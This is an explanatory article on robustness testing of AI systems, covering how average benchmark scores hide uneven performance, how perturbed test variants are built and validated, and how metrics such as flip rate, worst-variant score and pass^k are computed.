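# Robustness testing of AI systems beyond average benchmark scores

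## What an average score leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Each item has a rule for marking the answer. The tester runs the system on every item and reports a single aggregate score, usually the share of items the system got right. Robustness testing changes the items, or the conditions under which the system is tested on them, to see whether the system still performs as well. Researchers do this because an aggregate score supports a much narrower conclusion than most readers draw from it.

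*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, into three parts: a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (answering short word problems) and a metric (whether the answer matches the stored one exactly). Nobody can observe mathematical reasoning directly, so the word problems stand in for it. Construct validity is the degree to which a high score is good evidence of the ability a test's makers say it measures. Ordinary details of a test can weaken it. For example, students sit the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, and its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a score on it is a poor guide to how a system handles larger numbers.

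Bean and colleagues had 29 reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement, and when two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate (about 0.52, where 1 is perfect). Even allowing generously for this disagreement, most published comparisons between models included no estimate of how much chance could have affected the results.

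### One number, two groups of questions

A score of 90% on a benchmark does not establish that a system will get nine in ten similar questions right, or that its accuracy will hold in the reader's own line of work, under different phrasings, or on every attempt. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses part of this problem in its report AI 800-3. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider pool of similar questions, which it calls generalized accuracy, and estimates the latter for 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. Evaluations commonly conflate the two kinds of accuracy, according to Future Ethics' summary of the report.

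An average score can also hide poor performance on rare items within the benchmark itself. Suppose a benchmark has 900 everyday questions and 100 rare ones. A system that gets 95% of the everyday questions right (855) and 50% of the rare ones (50) scores 905 out of 1,000, or 90.5%. Another system that gets 815 everyday questions and 90 rare ones right also scores 90.5%. The second system would be far more accurate for a user who works only with the rare kind, but the published scores don't show this. Even if the first system got every rare question wrong, it would still score 85.5%.

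The weights in this average come from whoever built the benchmark, and they may have nothing to do with the mix of questions a given user will ask. If half the questions are everyday and half are rare, the first system's accuracy drops to 72.5%, even though the system itself is the same.

### How uneven are real benchmarks?

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes a measure called HARMONY, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model performs about equally well across the parts of a benchmark.

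To compute it they first need the parts, which they call subdomains. Subject labels are often missing or too coarse, so they sort items by the model's own behaviour: two items count as similar when the model assigns much the same probabilities to possible words on both, and a clustering algorithm gathers similar items into between 2 and 20 groups. They then take the model's accuracy in each group, aᵢ, the group's share of the items, wᵢ, and the overall average, μ, and give each group a weight:

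pᵢ ∝ wᵢ · exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

Here b is a bandwidth that grows with the typical spread of the group accuracies. A group far from the average loses weight quickly. After scaling the weights to add up to 1, they compute the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a quantity spreads over categories, and divide by its largest possible value for k groups:

HARMONY = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

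For the invented benchmark above, with everyday and rare questions as the two groups, the first system's HARMONY is about 0.17. A system scoring 90.5% in both groups would reach only about 0.47, because nine tenths of the items are in one group. A low value can therefore reflect uneven group sizes, uneven performance or both, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues acknowledge. The formula can also miss a large gap between groups. With 500 everyday questions at 95% and 500 rare ones at 50%, both groups are equally far from the average, so their weights are equal and HARMONY is a perfect 1. Such an exact case is unlikely in practice, because real benchmarks usually split into more than two groups. Still, HARMONY reflects the shape of the spread more than its size, so readers need the group scores to interpret it. Uzunoğlu and colleagues likewise present it as a complement to those scores.

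They computed HARMONY for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open models from five families (Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and OLMo 2), and found large differences between benchmarks. They then thinned out the over-represented subdomains by removing items that closely resembled others. Aggregate scores stayed fairly stable on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as the yes/no reading questions of BoolQ, but on benchmarks with low HARMONY, such as the biomedical questions of PubMedQA, they shifted substantially, often by more than chance would explain.

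On some benchmarks, the headline score depends heavily on how many near-duplicates the makers happened to include. Unequal cutting probably doesn't explain this result. The procedure cut up to half of the items from low-HARMONY benchmarks and as little as 5% from high ones, and heavier cutting should move scores more whatever the cause. But the pattern held when Uzunoğlu and colleagues reran the experiment with the same cut for every benchmark, at five levels from 10% to 50%. The pruned score isn't necessarily the correct one, since no one has shown that the pruned mix is closer to what users ask.

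The spread between group scores varies by benchmark. On BoolQ, the model Qwen3-4B scored 85.0% overall, and its ten groups all fell between 80.3% and 89.6%. On the college physics part of MMLU, a large multi-subject exam, the same model scored 58.8% overall, with 100% on solid-state physics and 11.8% on a group of questions about physical phenomena and their applications. Those two groups have only about 12 and 17 questions, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to luck. Qwen3-4B also beat the larger Qwen3-14B on electromagnetism by 83.3% to 66.7%, but that difference is five right answers against four and could easily be luck.

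Increasing a model's size does not reliably make its performance more even. Larger models performed less evenly in the Qwen and Llama families and more evenly in the Gemma and OLMo families. All 36 models are open and have at most 70 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

### What robustness means

HARMONY rearranges questions that are already in the benchmark, so it can't show how a system would answer new questions or reworded versions of the existing ones. Testers have to add those questions to find out.

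A perturbation is a deliberate, described change to a test item or to the conditions under which the tester asks it, such as misspelling a word or returning a database's columns in a different order. The altered item is called a variant. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", a definition taken from a 2022 technical specification of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). NIST is revising the framework that contains this text, but the definition looks settled because the draft of NIST's newer guidance on benchmark evaluations repeats it, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out.

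Some researchers define robustness more narrowly. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the word for how little a model's answers change when the input changes but its meaning doesn't. If a rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the level of performance stays the same, but twenty answers have changed. The system is robust by the ISO definition but not by the narrower one. When a perturbation changes the meaning enough to change the correct answer, a system that keeps its old answer fails.

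"A variety of circumstances" also doesn't specify which circumstances. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on standards for robustness assessment, argues that tests, metrics and pass marks must fit the conditions in which a system will operate. A claim that a system is robust is therefore incomplete without those conditions, just as "waterproof" is incomplete without a depth.

Many of the circumstances that matter involve distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it processes in use. The shift can come from using the system in a new hospital or a later year, or simply from how people type. *perturber* (2026), which describes a software tool for altering test items, notes that evaluators test language models on clean, fixed text, while real users enter typos, odd capitals and improvised formatting. Training can produce several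 systems that score alike on the original data but behave differently on the new data, a problem known as underspecification.

### Repetition, ordinary variation and attack

People often confuse three questions about a system, each of which needs its own experiment: whether it gives the same results when a test is repeated, whether it withstands ordinary variation, and whether it withstands an opponent who searches for failures.

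An average score doesn't show consistency, which means giving the same result each time exactly the same task is repeated. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so their results can vary. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as calling software tools, to complete a task.) Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time on 100 tasks. The first completes the same 70 tasks every time and fails the remaining 30, while the second has a 70% chance of success on every task at each attempt. Over five attempts at each task, the predictable agent completes 70 tasks all five times and the erratic one about 17. Evaluators write the chance that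 all of k attempts succeed as pass^k. The predictable agent's owner can find the 30 tasks it fails and give them to a person, but the erratic agent's owner can't do this because its failures aren't confined to particular tasks.

Testers study ordinary variation by changing conditions in ways that arise in normal use, without an attacker. One customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan", and an agent that handles only one of these requests is of limited use. Rabanser and colleagues also count tool failures and altered data formats as ordinary variation. Testers measure the average drop in performance across the changes that users can expect to meet.

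An average score can hide failures that an attacker can find by searching for them. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of robustness for image classifiers. Corruption robustness is the classifier's average accuracy over common corruptions such as blur or fog, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness is the lowest accuracy an attacker can force with small changes tailored to that classifier. The average can be high even when the minimum is very low, because the damaging changes may be so rare that no ordinary user would encounter one.

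Evidence from image systems supports treating robustness to adversarial attacks separately from robustness to random noise and everyday perturbations. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites a proof that a neural network can withstand random noise and remain open to attack, so a good result against noise is no evidence of security. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already beaten still made networks considerably more stable under everyday perturbations. Several evaluators now make the distinction explicitly. Rabanser and colleagues leave adversarial attacks out of their study, and Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) excludes "red-team" testing, the adversarial probing of systems for weaknesses.

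### From corrupted photographs to language models

Systematic tests of ordinary variation took their present form in image recognition. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the photographs of a standard benchmark. The error rate on clean photographs had fallen from 43.5% with AlexNet, an early deep network, to 23.9% with the later ResNet-50, but the extra errors caused by corruption had hardly changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that applies behavioural testing from software engineering to language systems. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) made robustness one of seven measures for 30 general-purpose language models. The score of one model, TNLG v2 from Microsoft and NVIDIA, fell from 72.6% to 38.9%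 on a set of questions about stories. The lower figure uses the worst result over a set of changes such as typos, so the drop is steeper than a typical user would see. Some public rankings now include such tests. The Decision Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis includes a check that a model's decision holds when the options move or change wording, or when the question is negated. Common definitions have developed more slowly. Separate studies had been writing their own versions of the same change, so their results could not be properly compared. The catalogue in *perturber* lists 68 perturbations in 11 groups and is meant to give each one a standard definition.

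## Making altered test items and checking that they are valid

A variant is useful only if the tester knows its correct answer, and a careless rewording can change that answer without anyone noticing. Most of the work in building a robustness test is therefore determining the correct answers before running any system.

The tester starts by picking an original item and confirming that its stored answer is right, because any mistake in it carries over to every variant. Next, the tester describes the change precisely enough for someone else to repeat it and writes down how it should affect the correct answer. The correct answer should stay the same in a same-answer test and change in a known way in a changed-answer test. After recording this, the tester generates the variant, has it checked, and freezes the finished set so that nobody can edit it once results come in. An original item and its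 variants form a family.

### A train journey in seven versions

Take this item: "A train leaves at 14:20 and arrives at 16:05 on the same day. How long does the journey take?" The answer is 1 hour 45 minutes. Six changes give six variants:

| Change | Variant | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | A train sets off at 14:20 and reaches its destination at 16:05 the same day. How much time does the trip take? | 1 hour 45 minutes |
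| Typing errors | A trian leaves at 14:20 and arrvies at 16:05 on teh same day. How long does the journey take? | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Irrelevant detail | A train with eight carriages leaves at 14:20 and arrives at 16:05 on the same day. How long does the journey take? | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| New times | A train leaves at 09:50 and arrives at 13:15 on the same day. How long does the journey take? | 3 hours 25 minutes |
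| Missing arrival time | A train leaves at 14:20. How long does the journey take? | Nobody can tell without the arrival time |
| Another language | Ein Zug fährt um 14:20 Uhr ab und kommt am selben Tag um 16:05 Uhr an. Wie lange dauert die Fahrt? | 1 hour 45 minutes |

The new times and the missing arrival time make changed-answer tests, and the other four are same-answer tests.

Even an item this simple is easy to spoil. Typing errors must not be added to the digits, because swapping two of them turns 14:20 into 14:02 and makes the journey 2 hours 3 minutes. A seemingly harmless detail can also change the answer. If the train runs from London to Paris and the times are local, as they are on a timetable, the journey takes only 45 minutes because Paris is an hour ahead. Changing the times to 14:00 and 16:00 would make the calculation easier, since the original requires carrying over an hour.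 If the arrival time is removed, the marking rule has to accept any reply that points out that it is missing, including a request for it. For the German version, the tester has to decide whether a correct reply in English counts.

### Testing without an answer key

The practice of stating in advance how answers should relate comes from software testing. Testers often have no practical way to check a program's output. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Confirming that no shorter route exists may be as hard as the original problem. But if every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest route from B to A. The tester runs the program both ways, and if the two lengths differ, the program has a fault.

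A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the system, x₁ to xₙ are related inputs, Rᵢ is the relation between the inputs and Rₒ is the relation that must hold between the outputs. For a rewording, Rᵢ is "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and Rₒ is "the two answers are the same". For the train, moving both times half an hour later should not change the journey length. A tester could produce thousands of such pairs without working out any of the journey lengths.

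The drawback is that two wrong answers can satisfy the relation. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 such tests on three language models, using tasks that also had answer keys. In about 27% of the tests, the relation held even though the model's answer to the original was wrong. In about 11%, the relation failed although the answer to the original was right, and marking only the original would have missed those failures. Benchmark items usually come with stored answers, so a robustness tester can mark both versions and catch both kinds of error. The tester still needs the relation to work out the variant's correct answer.

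Whether a relation holds depends on the task. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent", which should leave a "positive" label unchanged. Cho and colleagues point out that if the system gives a sentiment score instead of a label, a similar swap, from "great" to "superb", may correctly raise the score.

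### CheckList and contrast sets

The earliest papers that Cho and colleagues found on metamorphic testing of language systems date from 2018. Two projects from 2020 set out general methods for building altered items. In CheckList, Ribeiro and colleagues describe three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple new items aimed at one skill, such as "The food is not poor" for negation. Each item has its own correct label and needs no original. An invariance test is a same-answer test. For example, swapping one city for another in a customer's tweet should not change the sentiment. A directional expectation test is a changed-answer test in which the tester may know only the direction of the change. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline should not make the sentiment more positive. The last two types work on unlabelled text because they only compare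 the predictions for the original and altered items.

Contrast sets address a different weakness, which is that benchmarks often contain accidental patterns that a system can follow to score well. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had researchers make small edits by hand that usually changed the correct answer but left the rest of the item intact, including any accidental pattern. One original item pairs two photographs with a true statement that two similarly coloured chow dogs are face to face in one image. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the statement false. A system that relied on the general look of the item would give the same answer to every version.

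Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and counted a system as consistent on a set only if it answered the original item and every variant correctly. On DROP, which tests reading and arithmetic together, the model they tested scored 79.9 on the original test and 54.2 on the variants, and it was consistent on 39% of the sets. They state that a contrast set can expose a failure but cannot confirm that a system has mastered the task, because nobody can write every nearby variant.

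### Rules, people and language models

Testers have three main sources of variants. The one that takes the least work is a rule, a short program that swaps neighbouring letters, changes the capitals or adds a sentence. Testers can describe a rule exactly and apply it to any number of items. Templates are similar. In CheckList, "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" gives 1,000 sentences with ten words for each slot. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 18 practitioners to test a model for two hours. Those who had a list of language skills and the template tools wrote an average of 13.5 tests with about 198 cases each, compared with 5.8 tests with about seven cases each for those without help.

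However, rules apply regardless of meaning. For example, a program that swaps neighbouring characters will scramble the digits of a departure time as well as the letters of a word.

Human writers can make changes that no simple rule can, especially ones that alter the answer. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the dataset's creators write these changes instead of hired crowd workers, because the creators know what each item is supposed to test. Writing each variant took one to three minutes for most of their datasets, or about 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 variants, but 15 minutes for sentence parsing.

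Hand-written paraphrases may also be more varied than automatic ones, though the evidence is thin. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that hand-written paraphrases of factual questions changed one model's scores by an average of 0.15 in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, while automatic paraphrases of reading questions changed them by 0.07. The paper attributes the larger change to the writers' varied language. But program-generated typos and case changes also affected scores more on the factual questions (0.12 against 0.04), so the choice of dataset probably explains much of the difference.

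Language models write fluently and cheaply, so testers now use them for most changes that are too complex for a rule, but the output still needs checking. When Cho and colleagues had a model misspell a word in "What is the capital of Chile?", it wrote "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which many people would struggle to read. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to make 17 kinds of small change, from spelling to Singaporean English, to items from four language tasks, aiming for about 100 variants for each kind of change in each task. Four crowd workers compared each variant with the original and the instruction, and judged whether the model had made the intended change and left a sensible text. Control questions, in which the change didn't match the instruction, helped to exclude careless workers. A variant was kept if most of the remaining workers approved it.

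In the second stage, workers answered the altered item from scratch, and the majority answer became the new key. This step was essential for negation. Adding a negation to a film review changed the correct sentiment in only 53% of cases, partly because the changes included double negatives and words like "seldom". A tester who assumed that negation always reverses the answer would have given nearly half of these items the wrong key.

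Between 50% and 93% of variants survived the first stage, depending on the kind of change. GPT-4o did best at casual style and worst at replacing a simple word with one built from a prefix or suffix. Crowd workers also agreed least about the prefix and suffix variants, so the half that survived are less certain than the rest. The checking cost €7,233, probably about one euro per variant. Otmakhova and colleagues suggest that kinds of change with survival rates above 80% need little human supervision, but a survival rate of 80% still means one faulty variant in five before checking.

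### Changing one part of the prompt at a time

A test item reaches a language model inside a prompt, and most of the prompt isn't the question. Habba, Dahan and colleagues (2025), in *A Task-Agnostic Framework for Multi-Prompt Generation*, present a tool called PromptSuite that splits a prompt into four parts:

- the instruction, such as "Answer the following question"
- the format, such as the labels "Q:" and "A:"
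- the demonstrations, which are solved examples placed before the question
- the content of the item itself

The tester chooses which parts to vary and how. Rules vary the spacing, typos and punctuation, and a language model rewrites the instruction or adds related background text to the item. If the tester varies one part and holds the other three fixed, any change in the score beyond chance must come from that part. Varying all four parts at once quickly multiplies the number of prompts, and three versions of each part make 81 prompts for every item. PromptSuite can draw a random sample of the combinations instead.

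Two people checked 100 of the rewritten instructions and found that 96% kept their meaning. One failure replaced "sentiment" with "emotional tone", which is vaguer. A 4% error rate is more serious for instructions than for questions, because every item in the benchmark may share the same bad instruction, while a bad paraphrase of a question spoils only one variant.

### When the meaning shifts

When an alteration is meant to keep the correct answer the same, the most damaging fault is an unnoticed change of meaning. If 5% of the altered items have a different correct answer from the originals, a system that answers every item correctly as written will score 95%, and the missing five points will look like fragility.

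Cho and colleagues examined 967 cases in which a model had apparently broken a metamorphic relation and found that only 62% were real failures. Faulty variants were the most common cause of false alarms. Rerunning the tests doesn't filter these out. When they ran failing tests ten times, 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty variants failed every time, compared with 21% of the real failures. Keeping only the most repeatable failures would therefore keep a larger share of the faulty variants than of the real failures. Established tools can also produce faulty variants. Zheng and colleagues cite a study which found that many publicly shared methods for rewriting computer code without changing its behaviour do sometimes change it.

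Some checks are automatic. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes software that compares the numbers in a reworded mathematics question with those in the original and requests a new paraphrase if they differ. This check would catch 14:20 changing to 14:02, but it would miss swapped departure and arrival times and would reject "twenty past two", a valid rewording of 14:20.

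Human checkers do better with a list of things to look for. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), native speakers checked paraphrases with instructions to reject a sentence for errors such as a flipped negation, a changed number or name, a reversed comparison, or a swapped subject and object, but not merely for differences in style or word order.

Published acceptance rates measure different things. The 50% to 93% in FLUKE describes raw output before any filtering. For *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), people compared about 1,250 pairs of questions that had already passed automatic filters, and agreement that the two meant the same thing was above 92% on every dataset. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, report that 99.8% of the variants they judged kept all the information needed to answer. Their definition is narrower than sameness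 of meaning, since a variant passes if the correct answer stays the same and nothing essential is missing, but it is the right one for a same-answer test. GPT-4o both wrote the paraphrases and helped judge them, and a model may well overlook its own mistakes. Romanou and colleagues also used human annotators, which makes the result more credible.

### When people find the variant harder

A variant can have the same correct answer as the original and still be harder. A train that leaves at 23:20 and arrives at 01:05 the next day also takes 1 hour 45 minutes, but the calculation now has to account for midnight. If people also do worse on the variants, a drop in a system's score is weak evidence of a problem specific to the system.

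Researchers can check that altered test items are valid by having people answer both the original and altered versions. Gardner and colleagues did this for four datasets, using at least 100 originals and one variant of each. The researchers answered the items themselves, but nobody answered items they had written. The models' scores, by contrast, come from the full sets.

| Dataset | People: originals → variants | Model: originals → variants |
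|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 94.3 → 93.9 | 93.8 → 84.2 |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for or against a claim) | 91.5 → 90.3 | 90.3 → 85.7 |
| Quoref (working out who or what a text refers to) | 95.2 → 88.4 | 70.5 → 55.4 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 76.0 → 73.0 | 47.7 → 32.5 |

On film reviews, people lost almost nothing while the model lost 9.6 points, so harder questions can't explain the model's drop. The Quoref result is less clear, because people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1. Some of the model's loss may come from variants that were harder or badly written. With so few items, a human difference of a few points could also be due to chance.

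### When nobody would write it

Some variants are valid questions but unlike anything a user would type. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, inserted negations into existing questions, producing items such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They checked that each question was grammatical, unambiguous and a true negation of the original. Any city except Madrid would be a correct answer to this example, yet the eight models they tested repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of the cases where they had answered the original question correctly. This is good evidence about how models process negation, but much weaker evidence about how often real users will get a wrong answer, because few people ask questions like these.

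Checkers can rate naturalness separately from meaning, as the native speakers did for *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*. Text with a common typo is still natural, and error-free text may be unnatural if its English is stiff and formal. For predicting performance in use, the best comparison is a sample of what users have typed.

### When the generating model leaves its style

A language model asked to paraphrase a question may also make its wording more standard. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases by GPT-4o did little to lower the scores of most models they tested and occasionally raised the scores of open models. They offer two explanations, which their data can't distinguish: the models may be robust to rewording, or the paraphrases may be easier because a language model writes in a standard way that other models handle well.

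FLUKE found that GPT-4o, unlike the other models tested, often scored higher at finding names in sentences it had rewritten than in the originals. Otmakhova and colleagues think that rewriting the words around a name made the unchanged name easier for GPT-4o to detect. The simplest precaution is to test a system only on variants that a different model wrote. A tester can also have people write some of the paraphrases and compare the system's scores on the human-written and machine-written ones. If the system does clearly better on the machine-written ones, and people find both groups equally hard, the machine's style is probably helping.

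### Freezing the set

Testers have to finish checking variants before the results arrive, and they have to check both the variants that systems pass and those that systems fail. If they inspect only the failures and remove the faulty variants among them, the score rises because the faulty variants that the system happened to pass stay in. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the writing process because seeing a model's answers would lead writers to fit the variants to that model's peculiarities. The group does accept a quick look at a handful of early examples.

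The frozen set should contain the full text of every variant, because a language model given the same instructions again may write different ones. The model that Cho and colleagues used, for example, had no setting to make its random choices repeatable. The tester should also keep the original items, the generating model's version and instructions, the checkers' verdicts and the number of variants rejected. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, checkers corrected faulty paraphrases instead of discarding them, and the dataset marks which ones they rewrote. Correcting them keeps the set from containing only items that were easy to paraphrase. If someone finds a fault after the freeze, the tester should correct or remove the variant, rescore every system on the revised set, and publish it under a new version number.

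## Scoring a test that has several versions of each question

Running a system on a frozen test set produces a grid of results, with a row for each item and a column for each version of it, including the original. The tester has to reduce this grid to a few numbers, and which of two systems looks better can depend on the numbers chosen. For N items with m variants each, sᵢⱼ is the result on version j of item i, where j = 0 is the original. It is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the share of right answers if the tester makes several attempts at each version.

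### Comparing the variants with the originals

The mean over variants is an ordinary benchmark score for the altered items alone:

V = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/m) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ, with j running from 1 to m

This number helps someone decide whether a system will succeed often enough with users who phrase things in many ways, as long as the mix of variants resembles what those users write. Like any average, it hides failures concentrated in one kind of variant. If O is the score on the originals, the robustness gap is O − V. A buyer who has seen only the published score can use the gap to judge how far to mark it down. (The industry consortium MLCommons applies the same kind of subtraction to safety scores and calls the result the Resilience Gap.)

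Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 original items right and 84 of their variants, with one variant per item. Nine items went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. The gap is 6 points, which is the nine losses minus the three gains. The flip rate counts both:

F = (number of items whose result changed) / N = 12/100 = 12%

The flip rate is useful when a change in either direction causes trouble, such as when a company is deciding whether it can promise the same outcome to two customers who make the same request. It doesn't show whether the system did better or worse overall, and it doesn't count answers that change from one mistake to another.

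The relative drop is (O − V)/O, or 6.7% in this example. Testers use it to compare systems that start from different levels, but it can mislead them. A fall from 90% to 80% is a relative drop of 11%, and a fall from 50% to 40% is a relative drop of 20%, so the weaker system looks more fragile. The stronger system looks more fragile if testers compare error rates instead, because its error rate doubled from 10% to 20%, while the weaker system's rose by a fifth, from 50% to 60%. Readers need both O and V to see this.

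Calculating the relative drop for each item and then averaging causes further problems. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* points out that a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a drop of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a drop of −700%, so a few improvements can dominate the average. If the original score is 0 and the variants do better, the drop is undefined, and testers leave the item out. In the example above, that would remove the three items that improved and raise the average drop from 6.7% to 9.3%.

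The paper proposes Cohen's h instead, a standard statistical measure of the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √V − 2 arcsin √O

Here O and V can be the scores for a single item. Dividing h by π puts it on a scale from −1 to 1, where a move from 0.8 to 0.1 is −0.5 and the reverse move is 0.5. The rescaled value is harder to explain to a customer than a gap in percentage points, and positive and negative changes still cancel when testers average them. For example, on a test of recognising abusive statements, the score of IBM's Granite-Chat model fell from 71% to 67%. The average rescaled change was −0.04, but the average absolute change was 0.18.

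### Spread and the worst version

When version j means the same thing for every item, such as a particular wording of the instructions, the tester can calculate a score Sⱼ for each version over the whole benchmark and report the range, max Sⱼ − min Sⱼ. A developer can use the range to decide whether the wording is worth working on. The range depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so it doesn't show how the other versions did.

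*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) measures unreliability with a less extreme kind of range. It repeats each task many times, scores every conversation from 0 to 100, and subtracts the 10th percentile from the 90th. It reports this range alongside the average and the 90th percentile, because a fall in the average from 90 to 60 could mean that the model has lost ability, reliability or both. A system that scores 60 every time has the same average as one that scores 100 in six conversations out of ten and 0 in the other four, but the first has an unreliability of 0 and the second has an unreliability of 100.

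"Worst variant" can mean two different scores. The lowest Sⱼ shows what a developer risks by picking one bad wording for everyone. The other score takes the worst version of each item separately:

W = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ sᵢⱼ

*Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?* (2024) uses this item-by-item form together with a best-case score, which replaces the minimum with the maximum. W is never higher than the lowest Sⱼ and can be far lower, because different items may fail in different versions. W suits high-stakes uses in which a failure on any wording is unacceptable. However, it treats an item that fails in one version out of ten the same as one that fails in all ten.

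With one attempt per version, W is also the all-correct score, the share of families in which the system gets every version right:

A = (1/N) Σᵢ (sᵢ₀ × sᵢ₁ × … × sᵢₘ)

Gardner and colleagues scored their contrast sets in this way.

### Two systems that both average 90%

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items in four versions each, and the tester makes one attempt at each version. A steady system gets the same 90 items right in every version. An erratic system has a 90% chance of success on every attempt, whatever the item or the wording. On average, they would score as follows:

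| Score | Steady system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the four versions | 90% | 90% |
| Robustness gap | 0 points | 0 points |
| Flip rate between any two versions | 0% | 18% |
| Range of the four version scores | 0 points | about 6 points |
| Lowest version score | 90% | about 87% |
| At least one version right | 90% | 99.99% |
| All four versions right | 90% | 65.6% |

The erratic system's all-correct score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656. For a company whose customers each ask one question, the two systems make the same number of mistakes. If one mistake among four related requests ruins a whole job, the steady system is much better. If software can check the answers and keep a correct one, the erratic system is better.

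A low all-correct score is not evidence that a system is sensitive to wording or that it is erratic. The erratic system scores low even though wording has no effect on it, and a system that gets the same 66 items right in every version and fails the other 34 has almost the same score. The erratic system's mean over versions is 90% and the other system's is 66%, so testers should always report the mean beside the all-correct score.

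### Several attempts at the same version

Testers often repeat each version to separate the effect of the wording from the randomness of the system. If they make n attempts and c succeed, they can estimate two quantities for any k up to n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents. If a system succeeds in five of six attempts, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six. Five of those choices contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Every choice contains a success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. Raising the success rate of 5/6 to the fourth power overestimates pass^4 on average, and here it gives 48%.

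Pass@k is the right score for choosing a system to write code when the programmer has automatic tests, because the programmer can generate several attempts and keep one that passes. Without such a check, a user with four different answers doesn't know which to believe. A high best-case score can also come from guessing, and *MultiQ&A* (2025) considers this limit for multiple-choice questions. Someone who guesses at random among four options on five versions of a question has a 76% chance of getting at least one right and about a 0.1% chance of getting all five right.

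For repeated, unsupervised work, pass^k is the better metric. It doesn't show whether failures come from a few tasks the system can never do or from occasional mistakes on many tasks.

### Why k has to be fixed

All-correct scores fall as the number of attempts grows, even for a system whose accuracy doesn't depend on wording. A system with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt gets four out of four right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴) and sixteen out of sixteen right 61.4% of the time (0.97¹⁶).

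The lowest version score falls for the same reason. For the erratic system above, it averages about 87% with four versions and about 85% with sixteen, while the range grows from about 6 points to about 11. A tester therefore has to fix the number of versions and attempts before running the test and report both with the result. A worst-case score from twenty rewordings isn't comparable with one from five. A range between percentiles is less affected, because it stabilizes as the number of runs increases.

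Pass marks based on the worst case need the same care. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) studies problems that a model always solves in their original form. It labels a problem "robust" if accuracy falls by at most 0.10 under the worst of seven kinds of perturbation, and "spurious" if it falls by at least 0.25. Suppose a tester ran each problem eight times under each kind of perturbation, and the model's true success rate was 95% whatever the wording. Each kind would have about a 6% chance of showing a fall of 0.25 or more, so about a third of the problems would be labeled "spurious" by chance under at least one of the seven.

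### Humanity's First Exam

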